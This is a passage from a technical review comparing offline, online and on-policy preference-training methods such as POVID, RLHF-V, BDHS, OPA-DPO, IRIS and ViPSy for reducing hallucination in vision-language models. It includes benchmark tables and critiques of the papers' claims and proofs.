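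This comparison is less controlled than Tang and colleagues' experiment on text, in which both arms used the same preference information. Here the offline arm learns from people's corrections or from errors that another model inserted, while the online arm learns from the annotator's choices. The difference in labelling probably matters little, because the annotator agreed with the existing labels on more than 90% of held-out pairs from both datasets. But a person who corrects a response can supply a better one than the policy would have written, while the annotator can only choose between the responses it receives.

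### How the two datasets were built

In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) made POVID by adding errors to existing answers. They drew 17,000 examples at random from the 150,000 conversations already used to fine-tune LLaVA. The original answer became the chosen response. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote the rejected response by inserting plausible hallucinations.

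In captions, GPT-4V added objects that often appear with those in the picture, changed how objects relate to each other, or changed attributes such as colour. For example, one original caption describes two men in a small boat, one of them watching a television. The rejected version adds fishing poles and has both men watching the television. For reasoning questions, GPT-4V changed the reasoning and, where necessary, the final answer.

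Some of the original answers do not match the images. But the rejected response usually keeps any mistakes in the original and adds more, so the chosen response should still be better.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, took the opposite approach. They collected answers from Muffin, another image-language model, and asked people to rewrite only the parts that were wrong. They used the corrected answer as the chosen response and the original as the rejected response. The first version of the dataset had 1,400 prompts, and its corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. Of these corrections, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. Amirloo and colleagues used a later version with 5,700 pairs and more varied images and responses.

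Yu and colleagues chose corrections over rankings because people often struggle to say which of two long answers is better when each has its own mistakes. Two separately written answers also differ in style and wording, which makes it harder for training to isolate the errors. In their test, 200 corrected pairs reduced hallucination about as much as roughly 2,000 ranked pairs. They used a variant of DPO that gives corrected words extra weight. People found hallucinations in 55.5% of responses after training with this variant and 57.5% after ordinary DPO.

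### The results

The table gives Amirloo and colleagues' scores. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Before training | POVID offline | POVID online | POVID mixed | RLHF-V offline | RLHF-V online | RLHF-V mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POPE | 86.40 | 88.09 | 86.49 | 88.03 | 83.86 | 85.40 | 85.57 |
| MMHal-Bench, original | 2.95 | 3.16 | 2.88 | 2.83 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 2.94 |
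| MMHal-Bench, image-judged | 2.75 | 3.07 | 2.94 | 3.10 | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.16 |
| Object recall | 68.13 | 73.48 | 68.45 | 74.53 | 64.26 | 68.13 | 67.82 |
| LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild | 80.85 | 78.63 | 82.61 | 82.75 | 70.58 | 79.66 | 78.46 |
| MM-Vet | 43.94 | 40.60 | 43.26 | 42.80 | 37.16 | 41.01 | 41.10 |
| TextVQA | 64.85 | 64.56 | 64.88 | 64.93 | 64.75 | 64.94 | 65.06 |
| GQA | 64.23 | 64.12 | 64.31 | 64.47 | 62.89 | 64.05 | 64.10 |

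On POVID, offline DPO led online DPO by 1.6 points on POPE and 5.0 on object recall, and was ahead on both versions of MMHal-Bench. Online DPO led by 4.0 points on LLaVA-Bench and 2.7 on MM-Vet, but hardly changed POPE or object recall from their starting scores.

It is less clear whether offline training on POVID damaged conversation. The paper gives the untrained model's LLaVA-Bench score as 80.85 in one place and 78.96 in another, and the offline score of 78.63 is barely below the lower figure. The fall in MM-Vet is clearer because the paper gives the same starting score, 43.94, in both places.

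On RLHF-V, online DPO clearly beats offline DPO on POPE, object recall, LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet. The two are practically tied on the image-judged version of MMHal-Bench. On the original version, online scores 3.10 and offline 3.15, although the paper describes online as better on every benchmark. That test has 96 questions graded from 0 to 6, so the difference is about five points in total, which a single question could account for.

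Much of that advantage comes from lowering scores less than offline training does. After online training on RLHF-V, the model still scored below its starting point on POPE, LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet, and its object recall was unchanged. It matched offline training's gain on the image-judged MMHal-Bench, but lost only one point on LLaVA-Bench, compared with ten after offline training.

Differences of one or two points on POPE need careful interpretation because its answer key contains errors. Amirloo and colleagues checked 100 answers that POPE had marked wrong and found the key incorrect or disputable in about 20. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) relabelled all 500 images in the most common version of the test. They found that 9.3% of the key's "yes" answers were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of its "no" answers. A model that correctly answers "no" to the mislabelled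 questions loses points. InternVL2.5-78B, which answered "yes" to only 44% of the questions, rose from twelfth of 17 models to second with the corrected key. The low POPE score after offline training on RLHF-V may therefore partly reflect justified "no" answers, although the falls in object recall and LLaVA-Bench scores have other causes.

### Why constructed pairs can teach more about hallucination

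Amirloo and colleagues attribute POVID's offline advantage to its pairs, which are designed to reduce hallucination. Two responses sampled from the policy may not give as strong a signal.

By the earlier calculation, a policy that hallucinates 10% of the time gives a useful pair on 18% of prompts. Online sampling on POVID's 17,000 prompts would therefore yield about 3,060 useful pairs per pass, whereas nearly all of POVID's own 17,000 pairs contrast an answer with a version that has extra errors.

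Constructed pairs also concentrate the training signal on the error. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. If two responses are identical up to token $k$, the earlier terms cancel:

$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)=\sum_{t\ge k}\log\pi(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\sum_{t\ge k}\log\pi(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t}).$$

Suppose the chosen response is "There is a plate beside the knife" and the rejected one is "There is a fork beside the knife". The shared opening, "There is a", has no effect on the loss. The update mainly makes "plate" more likely and "fork" less likely at that point. The words that follow also matter, because their context differs between the two responses, but their effects often largely cancel. Two separately sampled responses may differ from the first word, so training on them also changes the policy's phrasing, length and choice of detail.

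This explains why constructed pairs can work well, but not why the offline arm did so much worse on RLHF-V, whose pairs also differ by small edits. One difference is who wrote the chosen responses. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, call a response on-policy if the reference model gives it more than a negligible probability, whoever wrote it. By this looser definition, POVID's chosen answers are on-policy because LLaVA learned from them during fine-tuning, while RLHF-V's corrections are often off-policy. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can never learn a response that the reference model gives almost no probability, and *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) repeats the argument. That claim is too strong, because a language model gives every possible response some probability, but a very unlikely response may well be harder to learn.

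POVID's advantage may also come partly from the tests. GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers using COCO's captions and object positions, and object recall and the usual version of POPE both test for COCO's labelled objects. The offline arm was therefore trained on answers that tend to mention these objects, while the online arm used only the images and prompts. This could explain why online training left both scores almost unchanged.

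POVID's results vary across other tests. Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the pairs, then ran a second stage with noisy images, and reported that the share of captions mentioning an absent object fell from 66.8% to 31.8%. When Yang and colleagues retested the released model on a similar benchmark, the share was 50.7%, against 55.7% for the original LLaVA. The released model was also slightly less accurate than the original on POPE's hardest setting. Yang and colleagues point out that GPT-4V's errors are not the model's own, so training against them may leave the model's usual hallucinations in place.

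### When does mixing help?

On POVID, mixed DPO kept most of the benefits of offline and online DPO. It nearly matched offline DPO on POPE and online DPO on MM-Vet, and scored highest of the three on object recall, LLaVA-Bench and the image-judged MMHal-Bench. The paper overstates these results by describing them as a consistent improvement over both methods, since mixed DPO scored lowest on the original MMHal-Bench.

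Mixed DPO scored 82.8 on LLaVA-Bench and 74.5% on object recall, above the midpoints between the offline and online scores (80.6 and 71.0%). A likely reason is that training doesn't require all of the stored pairs. In a separate offline run on 5,000 randomly chosen POVID pairs, the model scored 88.18 on POPE, as high as with all 17,000. If the benefit of the stored pairs levels off this early, replacing half of them with new samples loses little of that benefit.

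On RLHF-V, the stored pairs added little benefit. Mixed DPO scored within about a point of online DPO on most tests, and its image-judged MMHal-Bench score of 3.16 was lower than that of either offline or online DPO alone. The main reason to mix here would be to roughly halve the sampling and judging.

Even on POVID, some offline runs came close to mixed DPO without any sampling:

| Training on POVID | POPE | MMHal-Bench, image-judged | Object recall | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
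| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed DPO | 88.03 | 3.10 | 74.53 | 82.75 | 42.80 |
| Offline DPO, 5,000 pairs | 88.18 | 2.93 | 71.80 | 81.89 | 43.39 |
| Offline IPO | 87.62 | 3.11 | 69.81 | 82.34 | 43.99 |
| Offline SLiC | 88.28 | 3.15 | 74.32 | 81.99 | 41.51 |

SLiC, like IPO, gives no reward for widening the gap between two responses beyond a certain point. Both scored over three points higher on LLaVA-Bench than offline DPO on the full dataset. This fits Hu and colleagues' argument that some of offline DPO's faults come from its loss rather than the fixed data. A different loss, or training on fewer pairs, could therefore have preserved much of the conversational ability that online sampling seemed to protect. Amirloo and colleagues expected online versions of IPO and SLiC to do even better, but did not test them.

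Developers can also use the two kinds of data one after the other. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained first with offline DPO and then with online DPO on the same text prompts.

### The effect of a weaker annotator

Amirloo and colleagues repeated the online run on POVID's prompts with LLaVA 1.6-7B as the annotator, so a copy of the policy's starting model judged its responses. The image-judged MMHal-Bench score was 2.72, compared with 2.94 with the 34-billion-parameter annotator and 2.75 before training, so the weaker annotator produced no gain on this test. MM-Vet was 40.7, compared with 43.3 with the stronger annotator, and LLaVA-Bench was about one point lower. POPE scores hardly differed, but neither annotator had improved them much.

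The smaller model was also less accurate on stored pairs, picking the labelled winner in 82% of held-out RLHF-V pairs and 93% of POVID pairs, against 94% and 98.6% for the larger model. It may be even less accurate on the policy's own samples. If the policy misreads part of an image, a copy of the same model is likely to misread it too, and may prefer the response that repeats the error.

A reward model trained on the preference data judged responses even less reliably. After training on POVID, a reward model based on LLaVA 1.6-7B was 99% accurate on held-out POVID pairs but only 34% accurate on RLHF-V, which is below chance. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that it had learned to score the original response above the edited one. This is correct for POVID, where GPT-4V's edits add errors, but wrong for RLHF-V, where people's edits remove them. Reinforcement learning with this reward model made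 the policy's responses collapse. Pairs that work well for offline DPO can therefore be poor data for training an annotator.

When a question has a known answer, a program can replace the fallible annotator. *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025) uses about 2,000 such questions, all multiple-choice or yes-or-no, to add online pairs to an offline dataset. The policy answers each question several times, and a program checks for the correct letter or word. This method is accurate and easy to run, but it can't judge free-form captions.

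### Making the model guess what it cannot see

Amirloo and colleagues also proposed Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling (BDHS), a way to train on captions without an annotator. It hides most of the image from the model and uses the model's guesses as rejected responses. The chosen response is an existing answer from the fine-tuning data, so no one has to judge which response is better.

The idea comes from the second stage of POVID, in which Zhou and colleagues added noise to the image. The noise made the model rely more on associations learned in training, such as predicting a fork beside a knife when the picture showed a plate. At each position, the model predicted the next token from the noisy image and the preceding words of the correct answer. Because no prediction was based on the model's earlier ones, the resulting text could be incoherent. In one of Amirloo and colleagues' examples,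 "The jetliner in the image is blue and red" became "The imageliner in the image is not. white." With too much noise, the model also began describing pixels.

BDHS produces a rejected response as follows:

1. The program hides a random 99% of the vectors that represent the image. LLaVA 1.6's image vectors contain a lot of repeated information, which is probably why hiding nearly all of them worked best.
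2. It splits the correct answer into sentences and cuts each one at a random point.
3. The model keeps the first part of each sentence and writes a new ending. It sees the correct version of the earlier sentences, so one error does not lead to others. If the kept part begins with "yes" or "no", the program swaps the word half of the time.
4. A separate model measures how similar the result is in meaning to the correct answer. If the two are too similar, the program tries again, up to five times in all. On the last attempt, the model writes the whole response without the correct answer as a guide.

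With this method, the model describes the blue and red jetliner as "white" and Big Ben as a tower that looks like a church steeple. One attempt changed the meaning of over 74% of the responses, and four attempts changed the meaning of over 90%. Even with the image completely hidden and no guidance, about 7% of the responses matched the correct answer. These matches may be due to chance or to memorisation during fine-tuning.

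Offline BDHS uses the starting model to generate the rejected responses before training, while online BDHS uses the current policy to generate them during training and keeps the chosen responses fixed. Online BDHS is a simpler form of online DPO because it needs only one new response per pair and no annotator.

Even in the online version, the rejected responses are not on-policy in the usual sense, because the policy would often write something else if given the whole image. This difference is useful because it lets training push the model away from what it would generate without the image. When a policy trains against its own ordinary samples with equal weights, the pushes away from them cancel out on average, as explained earlier. With BDHS, they cancel only where the image makes no difference to the response.

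The following runs all used the same 5,000 POVID prompts, images and chosen responses:

| Source of rejected responses | POPE | MMHal-Bench, image-judged | Object recall | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 86.40 | 2.75 | 68.13 | 80.85 | 43.94 |
| GPT-4V | 88.18 | 2.93 | 71.80 | 81.89 | 43.39 |
| BDHS, offline | 88.75 | 2.71 | 75.58 | 86.33 | 43.40 |
| BDHS, online | 88.83 | 2.99 | 74.09 | 85.03 | 43.12 |
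| GPT-4V and offline BDHS | 88.56 | 2.72 | 75.05 | 85.35 | 43.26 |
| GPT-4V and online BDHS | 88.38 | 2.81 | 74.00 | 84.01 | 45.46 |

Training on rejected responses from either version of BDHS gave better results on POPE, object recall and LLaVA-Bench than training on GPT-4V's, without help from a stronger model. All of these runs improved POPE and object recall, regardless of where the rejected responses came from. This supports the suspicion that POVID's chosen answers, which are based on COCO's labels, account for part of the improvement on those two tests.

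The two BDHS versions provide the cleanest test of online sampling in the study, because they differ only in whether the rejected responses are updated as the policy changes. Online sampling raised the image-judged MMHal-Bench score from 2.71 to 2.99 but lowered LLaVA-Bench by 1.3 points and object recall by 1.5. Adding GPT-4V's rejected responses to both versions gave the same pattern, with a smaller gain of 0.09 on MMHal-Bench. Although BDHS was designed to counter hallucination, the version without online sampling did not improve the image-judged score and mainly made captions more complete and conversation better.

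Hiding parts of the image worked better than adding noise. When Amirloo and colleagues replaced the hidden parts with noise in offline BDHS, the image-judged score fell to 2.48. With heavy noise, over 99% of the responses differed in meaning from the correct answer, but most only described the image as blurry. Adding POVID's original noise method to GPT-4V's rejected responses also lowered every score in the table except POPE. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on LLaVA-1.5, the same addition had reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 39.6% to 31.8%.

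## Studies of on-policy data for reducing image hallucination

BDHS takes its rejected responses from the model itself but keeps existing answers as the chosen ones. In other methods, the model writes both. Most papers on these methods introduce a new judge, loss or set of prompts along with the on-policy responses, so a better final score could come from any of these changes. Their ablations, which remove or replace one part at a time, are better evidence about on-policy data than their comparisons with rival methods.

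Most of the experiments use LLaVA-1.5-7B, an even older model than LLaVA 1.6, and three tests. In Object HalBench, the model describes 300 images in detail, and the main score is the share of descriptions that mention an object that isn't in the image. AMBER does the same for 1,004 images and also measures how many of the labelled objects the descriptions mention. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench is the share of the 96 answers that GPT-4 grades below 3 out of 6.

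### A classifier for the model's own responses

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, train in two rounds. The first is off-policy. The chosen response is the dataset's correct answer, and the rejected one is a response in which the model hallucinated. An extra fine-tuning loss on the correct answers encourages longer responses. The second round is on-policy:

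1. The model from the first round writes five responses to each prompt.
2. A classifier estimates the probability that each response contains a hallucination.
3. If some responses fall below 0.5 and others do not, the response with the lowest probability becomes the chosen one and the response with the highest becomes the rejected one.
4. If all five fall on the same side, the program drops the prompt.
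5. The model trains on the remaining pairs with a weighted DPO loss, using the first-round model as the reference.

The classifier is Qwen2-VL-7B with an added output layer. It receives the image, the question, the correct answer and the response. To train it, Yu, Xu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 grade 8,400 examples using the correct answer and a list of objects in the picture. DeepSeek-V3 reads only text, so it never saw the images. The classifier agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of held-out examples, but this doesn't measure how often either model would agree with a person looking at the picture.

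The weight on each pair depends on its margin $m$, the difference in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses:

$$w(m) = \frac{\nu^2-1}{(1+\nu e^{m})(1+\nu e^{-m})} + \frac{2}{\nu+1}, \qquad \nu = 3.$$

The first term is the probability of a tie in an extension of the Bradley-Terry model. The weight is 1 when the margin is zero and approaches 0.5 as the margin grows in either direction. The reasoning is that the model has already learned pairs with a large positive margin, while a large negative margin may mean that the label is wrong. The usual DPO weight $\sigma(-m)$ still applies, so the largest updates come from pairs that the model ranks wrongly by a moderate amount, with a margin of about −1.4.

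After both rounds, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 61% to 30%, a relative cut of 50.8%. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 55.0% to 12.3%, and the share of object mentions that were wrong fell from 16.0% to 3.0%. The reported 79.5% cut is the average of the two relative reductions on Object HalBench.

The descriptions became slightly less complete, mentioning 48.6% of AMBER's labelled objects instead of 51.6%. English scores on MMBench, a test of general ability, rose by about a point. Yu, Xu and colleagues also report that the 13-billion-parameter version surpassed GPT-4V. It hallucinated less often on MMHal-Bench (25% against 28%), but GPT-4V had a higher average grade there and mentioned more of AMBER's objects (67% against 48%).

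### What the ablations isolate

The table gives hallucination rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in per cent. Every run with a second round follows the same first round.

| Training | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.0 | 61 |
| First round only | 48.7 | 50 |
| Second round, dataset answers as chosen responses | 24.3 | 48 |
| Second round, model's own responses as chosen | 13.7 | 34 |
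| The same, without dropping any prompts | 19.0 | 65 |
| Full method, with weighted loss | 12.3 | 30 |

The third and fourth rows are the best test of on-policy data, because they share the same prompts, rejected responses and unweighted DPO loss. When the model wrote the chosen responses, the hallucination rate fell by a further 11 points on Object HalBench and 14 on MMHal-Bench. But the rows differ in more than who wrote those responses. A dataset answer may differ from the rejected response in length and phrasing throughout, so the loss also trains the model on style.

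The choice of prompts also favours the on-policy run. The program keeps a prompt only if at least one of the model's five responses seems free of hallucination. Dataset answers could still supply a good chosen response when all five seem to contain hallucinations, but the comparison excludes those prompts.

On Object HalBench, off-policy chosen responses achieved about 70% of the second-round improvement that on-policy responses did, but they made almost no difference on MMHal-Bench. The weighted loss added little by comparison, with gains equivalent to about four descriptions out of 300 and four answers out of 96.

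### When the chosen response also hallucinates

An annotator that only ranks responses always picks a winner, even when every response is wrong. If the model hallucinates on a prompt with probability 0.9, all five of its sampled responses will contain hallucinations 59% of the time, and one of them will still become the chosen response. With only two responses, this happens 81% of the time. Training can then reinforce errors that appear only in the chosen response, while errors that appear in both the chosen and rejected responses tend to cancel out of the loss, so the model keeps making them.

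Yu, Xu and colleagues designed their classifier to prevent this, and their ablation supports the design. Without the step that drops prompts, the model hallucinated on 65% of MMHal-Bench questions, more than before any training. But keeping every prompt also nearly doubled the training data and brought back prompts whose five responses were all good. For those prompts, DPO makes a good response less likely. The ablation therefore doesn't show how much of the harm came from these pairs and how much came from hallucinated winners.

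In *IRIS*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that the model can still learn from chosen responses that contain errors, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one more often than not. If the chosen response contains one error and the rejected one contains three, the model can learn to avoid the three even if it also learns the one. Results from RLAIF-V, an earlier method in which the starting model writes both responses and a stronger open model ranks them, support this. When Yang and colleagues retested it, its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 38%, compared with 61% for the untrained model. Error-free chosen responses therefore seem helpful but not essential. Requiring them also has a drawback, because the method drops the prompts that the model always gets wrong.

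### Does off-policy training leave the dominant hallucination in place?

Yu, Xu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Suppose a picture shows two cats, but the model's most likely next word is "three". They argue that off-policy training leaves "three" more likely than any correct alternative, whereas on-policy training can make a correct alternative more likely than "three".

Let $h$ be the most likely hallucinated token and $c$ any other token that isn't a hallucination. They claim that one step of supervised training on a token $z$ never shrinks the gap $p_h - p_c$, so $h$ stays more likely than $c$.

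The condition that $c$ must differ from $z$ excludes the case that matters, in which the chosen response is good, $z$ is the correct word, and training raises its probability directly. Suppose the correct word is "two", and the model gives "three" a probability of 60%, "two" 30% and a third word 10%. One fairly large training step on "two" changes these to about 32%, 59% and 9%, which makes "two" the most likely word.

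The gap between "three" and the third word has also shrunk, from 50 percentage points to 23, which contradicts the claim itself. The cause is a sign error at the end of the proof, which derives

$$p_h' - p_c' = (p_h - p_c) - \kappa\,\big[g(p_h) - g(p_c)\big], \qquad \kappa > 0,$$

where the primes mark probabilities after the step, and then shows that $g(p_h) \ge g(p_c)$. The bracket is therefore never negative, and subtracting it can only keep the gap the same or reduce it. The paper concludes the opposite. A weaker statement does hold for small steps: the hallucinated token stays ahead of tokens that training never raises.

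Even a corrected proof couldn't explain why on-policy data works better, because it would apply equally to a chosen response written by the model itself. It also leaves out the rejected response. In DPO, if the rejected response contains the model's dominant hallucination, training directly lowers the probability of that hallucination. This could happen in both arms of the ablation, since the model wrote all the rejected responses. The concern is stronger for datasets such as POVID, whose errors come from GPT-4V.

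Yu, Xu and colleagues also repeat the argument that DPO can't learn a response if the reference model gives it almost no probability. This is true as that probability approaches zero, but the reward can raise a probability by a very large factor. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of one response against another by about 22,000.

Even a response that the model has just written often has a low probability. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about one in five billion. Yang and colleagues define on-policy data using a fixed cut-off for the probability of a whole response, which would exclude many of the model's own samples. In their experiments, they use the average log-probability per token, which is a better measure.

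### Making corrected answers likely before DPO

Yang and colleagues want to keep expert corrections without the disadvantages of off-policy data. Their method, OPA-DPO, fine-tunes the model on the corrections before DPO begins:

1. The model answers 4,800 prompts.
2. GPT-4V compares each answer with the image and a reference answer, grades the hallucination in every sentence and rewrites the wrong sentences with as few changes as possible.
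3. The model trains on the reference answers and the corrected answers by ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
4. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model, which also becomes the reference model. The reference and corrected answers are the chosen responses, and the original answers are the rejected ones.

The DPO stage has two additional losses. One makes a good answer more likely with the intact image than with a copy that has 30% of its pixels hidden. The other penalises drops in the probability of the chosen responses.

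Fine-tuning comes first because DPO can lower its loss without making an unlikely answer likely. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the log-ratio rises by 6.9. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no change in the rejected answer, the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.33, even though the model would still almost never give the preferred answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that the weight drops towards zero after a single update. Their underlying point is sound, but a drop that large would require a far larger jump in probability.

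They measured the effect on 200 heavily corrected answers. DPO alone hardly changed the average log-probability of the answers' tokens, while the full method raised it substantially. The per-token KL divergence from the original model was 0.039 after DPO alone and 0.371 after the full method. Most of the latter came from fine-tuning, which had already brought the divergence to 0.276. However, the peak learning rate for fine-tuning was 20 times that for DPO, so DPO may have moved the model so little partly because its steps were small, and not only because the answers were off-policy.

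| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER | Object HalBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.7 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 28.0 |
| DPO stage only | 22.6 | 23.0 |
| Both | 11.6 | 13.0 |

Combining the stages worked much better than using either alone. But DPO without the fine-tuning (third row) still more than halved the hallucination rate on Object HalBench, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that DPO cannot learn from such corrections. The model can hallucinate less by learning to avoid its original errors, even if it never becomes likely to give GPT-4V's exact wording.

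The combined run also trained for longer and used the good answers in both stages, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of making them on-policy. Part of the improvement comes from the model mentioning fewer objects. The share of AMBER's objects that it mentioned rose from 51.6% to 52.8% after fine-tuning, then fell to 47.9% after DPO.

### Checking answers against a key

*Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* uses a program to check the online answers. Its method, MBPO, uses the GRPO loss instead of the DPO loss. The model writes 16 answers to each of about 2,000 questions, and earns a reward of 2 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question if all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, which has the same effect as dropping the prompt.

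The offline part has 10,000 pairs. The chosen response is an existing answer that is much more probable with the image than with a blank image. To get the rejected response, a program makes small changes to the image over 20 steps to make the chosen response less likely. The model then answers from the altered image, relying more on its learned expectations.

The results below are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a more recent model than LLaVA-1.5. Higher is better only for MM-Vet, the test of general ability.

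| Training | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench | MM-Vet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.1 | 42 | 62.2 |
| Offline pairs only | 7.5 | 38 | 61.3 |
| Online questions only | 9.1 | 36 | 63.0 |
| Both | 6.4 | 33 | 64.4 |

Training on the offline pairs reduced invented objects more than training on the online questions, which improved general ability more. The same was true of the older Qwen2-VL-7B, and the results on POVID in the previous section were similar. The comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of on-policy sampling itself, because the two parts also differ in their prompts, type of answer and amount of data. Still, training on short, checkable answers reduced invented objects in free-form descriptions.

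How the rejected responses were made also had a large effect. When random noise replaced the targeted changes to the image, offline training lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench only to 12.4%.

### Letting the model sort its own responses

IRIS uses no judge at all during preference training. Li, Yan and colleagues first fine-tune LLaVA-1.5-7B on the human-corrected answers from RLHF-V. The model then writes five responses to each prompt, and a program scores them by implicit reward, meaning how much more likely the latest stage of training has made each response, averaged over its tokens. It calculates this reward once with the image and once without it, and combines the two:

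$$S = r_{\text{image}} - 0.7\,\max(0,\; r_{\text{text}} - r_{\text{image}}).$$

The second term penalises responses that training has favoured more when the model can't see the image than when it can. A response with $r_{\text{image}} = 0.10$ and $r_{\text{text}} = 0.30$ scores −0.04, while one with $r_{\text{image}} = 0.08$ and $r_{\text{text}} = 0.02$ scores 0.08. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form the pair.

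Human corrections still influence the scores, because the implicit reward in the first round measures what the model learned from them. A human-corrected answer also serves as the chosen response when the program's filters would otherwise discard the sample.

Li, Yan and colleagues tested the fine-tuning and the source of the pairs separately. These are the hallucination rates after two rounds:

| Fine-tuning first | Source of pairs | AMBER | Object HalBench |
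| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Human corrections | 20.2 | 27.3 |
| Yes | Human corrections | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| No | Model's own responses | 14.4 | 18.3 |
| Yes | Model's own responses | 11.3 | 8.6 |

The model's own responses gave rates six to nine points lower, with or without fine-tuning. The runs without fine-tuning probably included some other step, though. They start from 43.3% on Object HalBench, while the untrained model scores 54.7% in the paper's main results. And without fine-tuning, the first round would compare the model with itself, so every response would score zero.

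The results depend on the loss as well as the pairs. Like OPA-DPO, IRIS adds a loss that makes the chosen response depend on the image. Training the model on its own pairs with the DPO loss alone raised its hallucination rate on AMBER from 25.5% after fine-tuning to 30.7%. Adding the image loss brought the rate down to 10.4%. On Object HalBench, the DPO loss alone lowered the rate from 24.0% to 18.0%.

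It is also unclear how well the scores detect hallucination. Sorting by $r_{\text{text}}$ alone, which ignores the image, gave an Object HalBench rate of 15.2%, and sorting by $r_{\text{image}}$ alone gave 14.1%. The combined score gave a better rate of 8.6%. A test with randomly chosen pairs would show how much of the improvement comes from sorting. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate fell only from 59% to 50%, and the whole drop came in the first round.

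### How good can training on fixed pairs be?

Two methods from 2026 improve offline training by changing how much weight the loss gives to different parts of the data. One of them, *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), gives less weight to easy pairs. It estimates difficulty using two existing models. CLIP measures how much better the chosen response matches the image than the rejected one, and LLaVA-1.5-7B measures how much more probable it is. When the difference is large, the method raises $\beta$ from 0.2 towards 0.4, so the pair moves the policy less.

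LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER was 36.4% before training. Training on 180,000 fixed pairs lowered it to 35.7% with plain DPO and 28.0% with DA-DPO. The larger benefit was to general ability, as accuracy on GQA fell from 62.0% to 45.3% after plain DPO but only to 59.8% after DA-DPO. Some of the damage attributed to offline data may therefore come from overtraining on obvious pairs. However, difficulty may not explain the whole difference, because the plain DPO scores come from a model that another team released and DA-DPO's average $\beta$ is about 50% higher.

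*Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces UE-DPO, which adjusts the weights of individual tokens. The method blurs the image to find tokens that the model predicts from the text when it should have used the image. It gives those tokens up to 30% more weight in the chosen response. In the rejected response, it reduces the penalty on tokens that depend on the image, since many of them may be correct.

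Comparing methods across papers is risky because the same test can give different results for the same model. On Object HalBench, Yang and colleagues report that 16% of the untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B's object mentions are wrong, while *IRIS* reports 26%. The table includes only results from papers in which the untrained model has nearly the same scores on all three tests.

| Method | Chosen responses | AMBER | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
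| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | – | 34.7 | 55.0–55.7 | 61 |
| RLAIF-V | Model's own | 16.2 | 16.0 | 38 |
| OPA-DPO | Reference and corrected answers | 11.6 | 13.0 | 45 |
| Yu, Xu and colleagues | Dataset answers, then model's own | 13.6 | 12.3 | 30 |
| UE-DPO on RLHF-V | Human corrections | 17.4 | 13.7 | 48 |
| UE-DPO on RLAIF-V data | Fixed AI-ranked responses | 12.5 | 11.6 | 37 |

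Offline training can match the on-policy methods at avoiding invented objects. Yu, Xu and colleagues' method has its clearest advantage on MMHal-Bench, where its hallucination rate is seven points below the next best.

The choice of dataset can matter more than the choice of loss. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, plain DPO reached an AMBER rate of 22.9% on RLHF-V and 13.4% on the RLAIF-V data. Reweighting tokens improved these rates by 5.5 and 0.9 points, respectively. The RLAIF-V dataset is nearly three times as large, so who wrote the responses doesn't fully explain the difference between the datasets.

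### On-policy responses in a fixed dataset

Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, show that on-policy responses don't require online training. Their method, ViPSy, builds all its preference pairs before DPO starts, using responses generated by the model that will be trained.

The model writes several captions of an image, and an image generator draws a new picture from each caption. A judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, identifies which objects each new picture shares with the original and combines the results into a list. An invented object is unlikely to appear in every caption, so the objects that recur are probably real. The model then writes eight descriptions with this list as a hint, and the judge picks the most and least accurate. DPO trains the model on that pair without the hint, so it has to learn to find the objects from the image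 alone.

ViPSy reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate from 51.3% to 4.0% on Object HalBench and from 36.8% to 9.6% on AMBER. OPA-DPO's rates on the same tests were 8.6% and 13.7%. ViPSy also improved scores on all three tests of general visual ability.

To test whether it matters which model writes the descriptions, Nam and Jeong had other models write them with the same hints. The table shows the average of five hallucination measures from Object HalBench and AMBER.

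| Author of the descriptions | Average hallucination score |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 25.24 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B itself | 3.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.22 |
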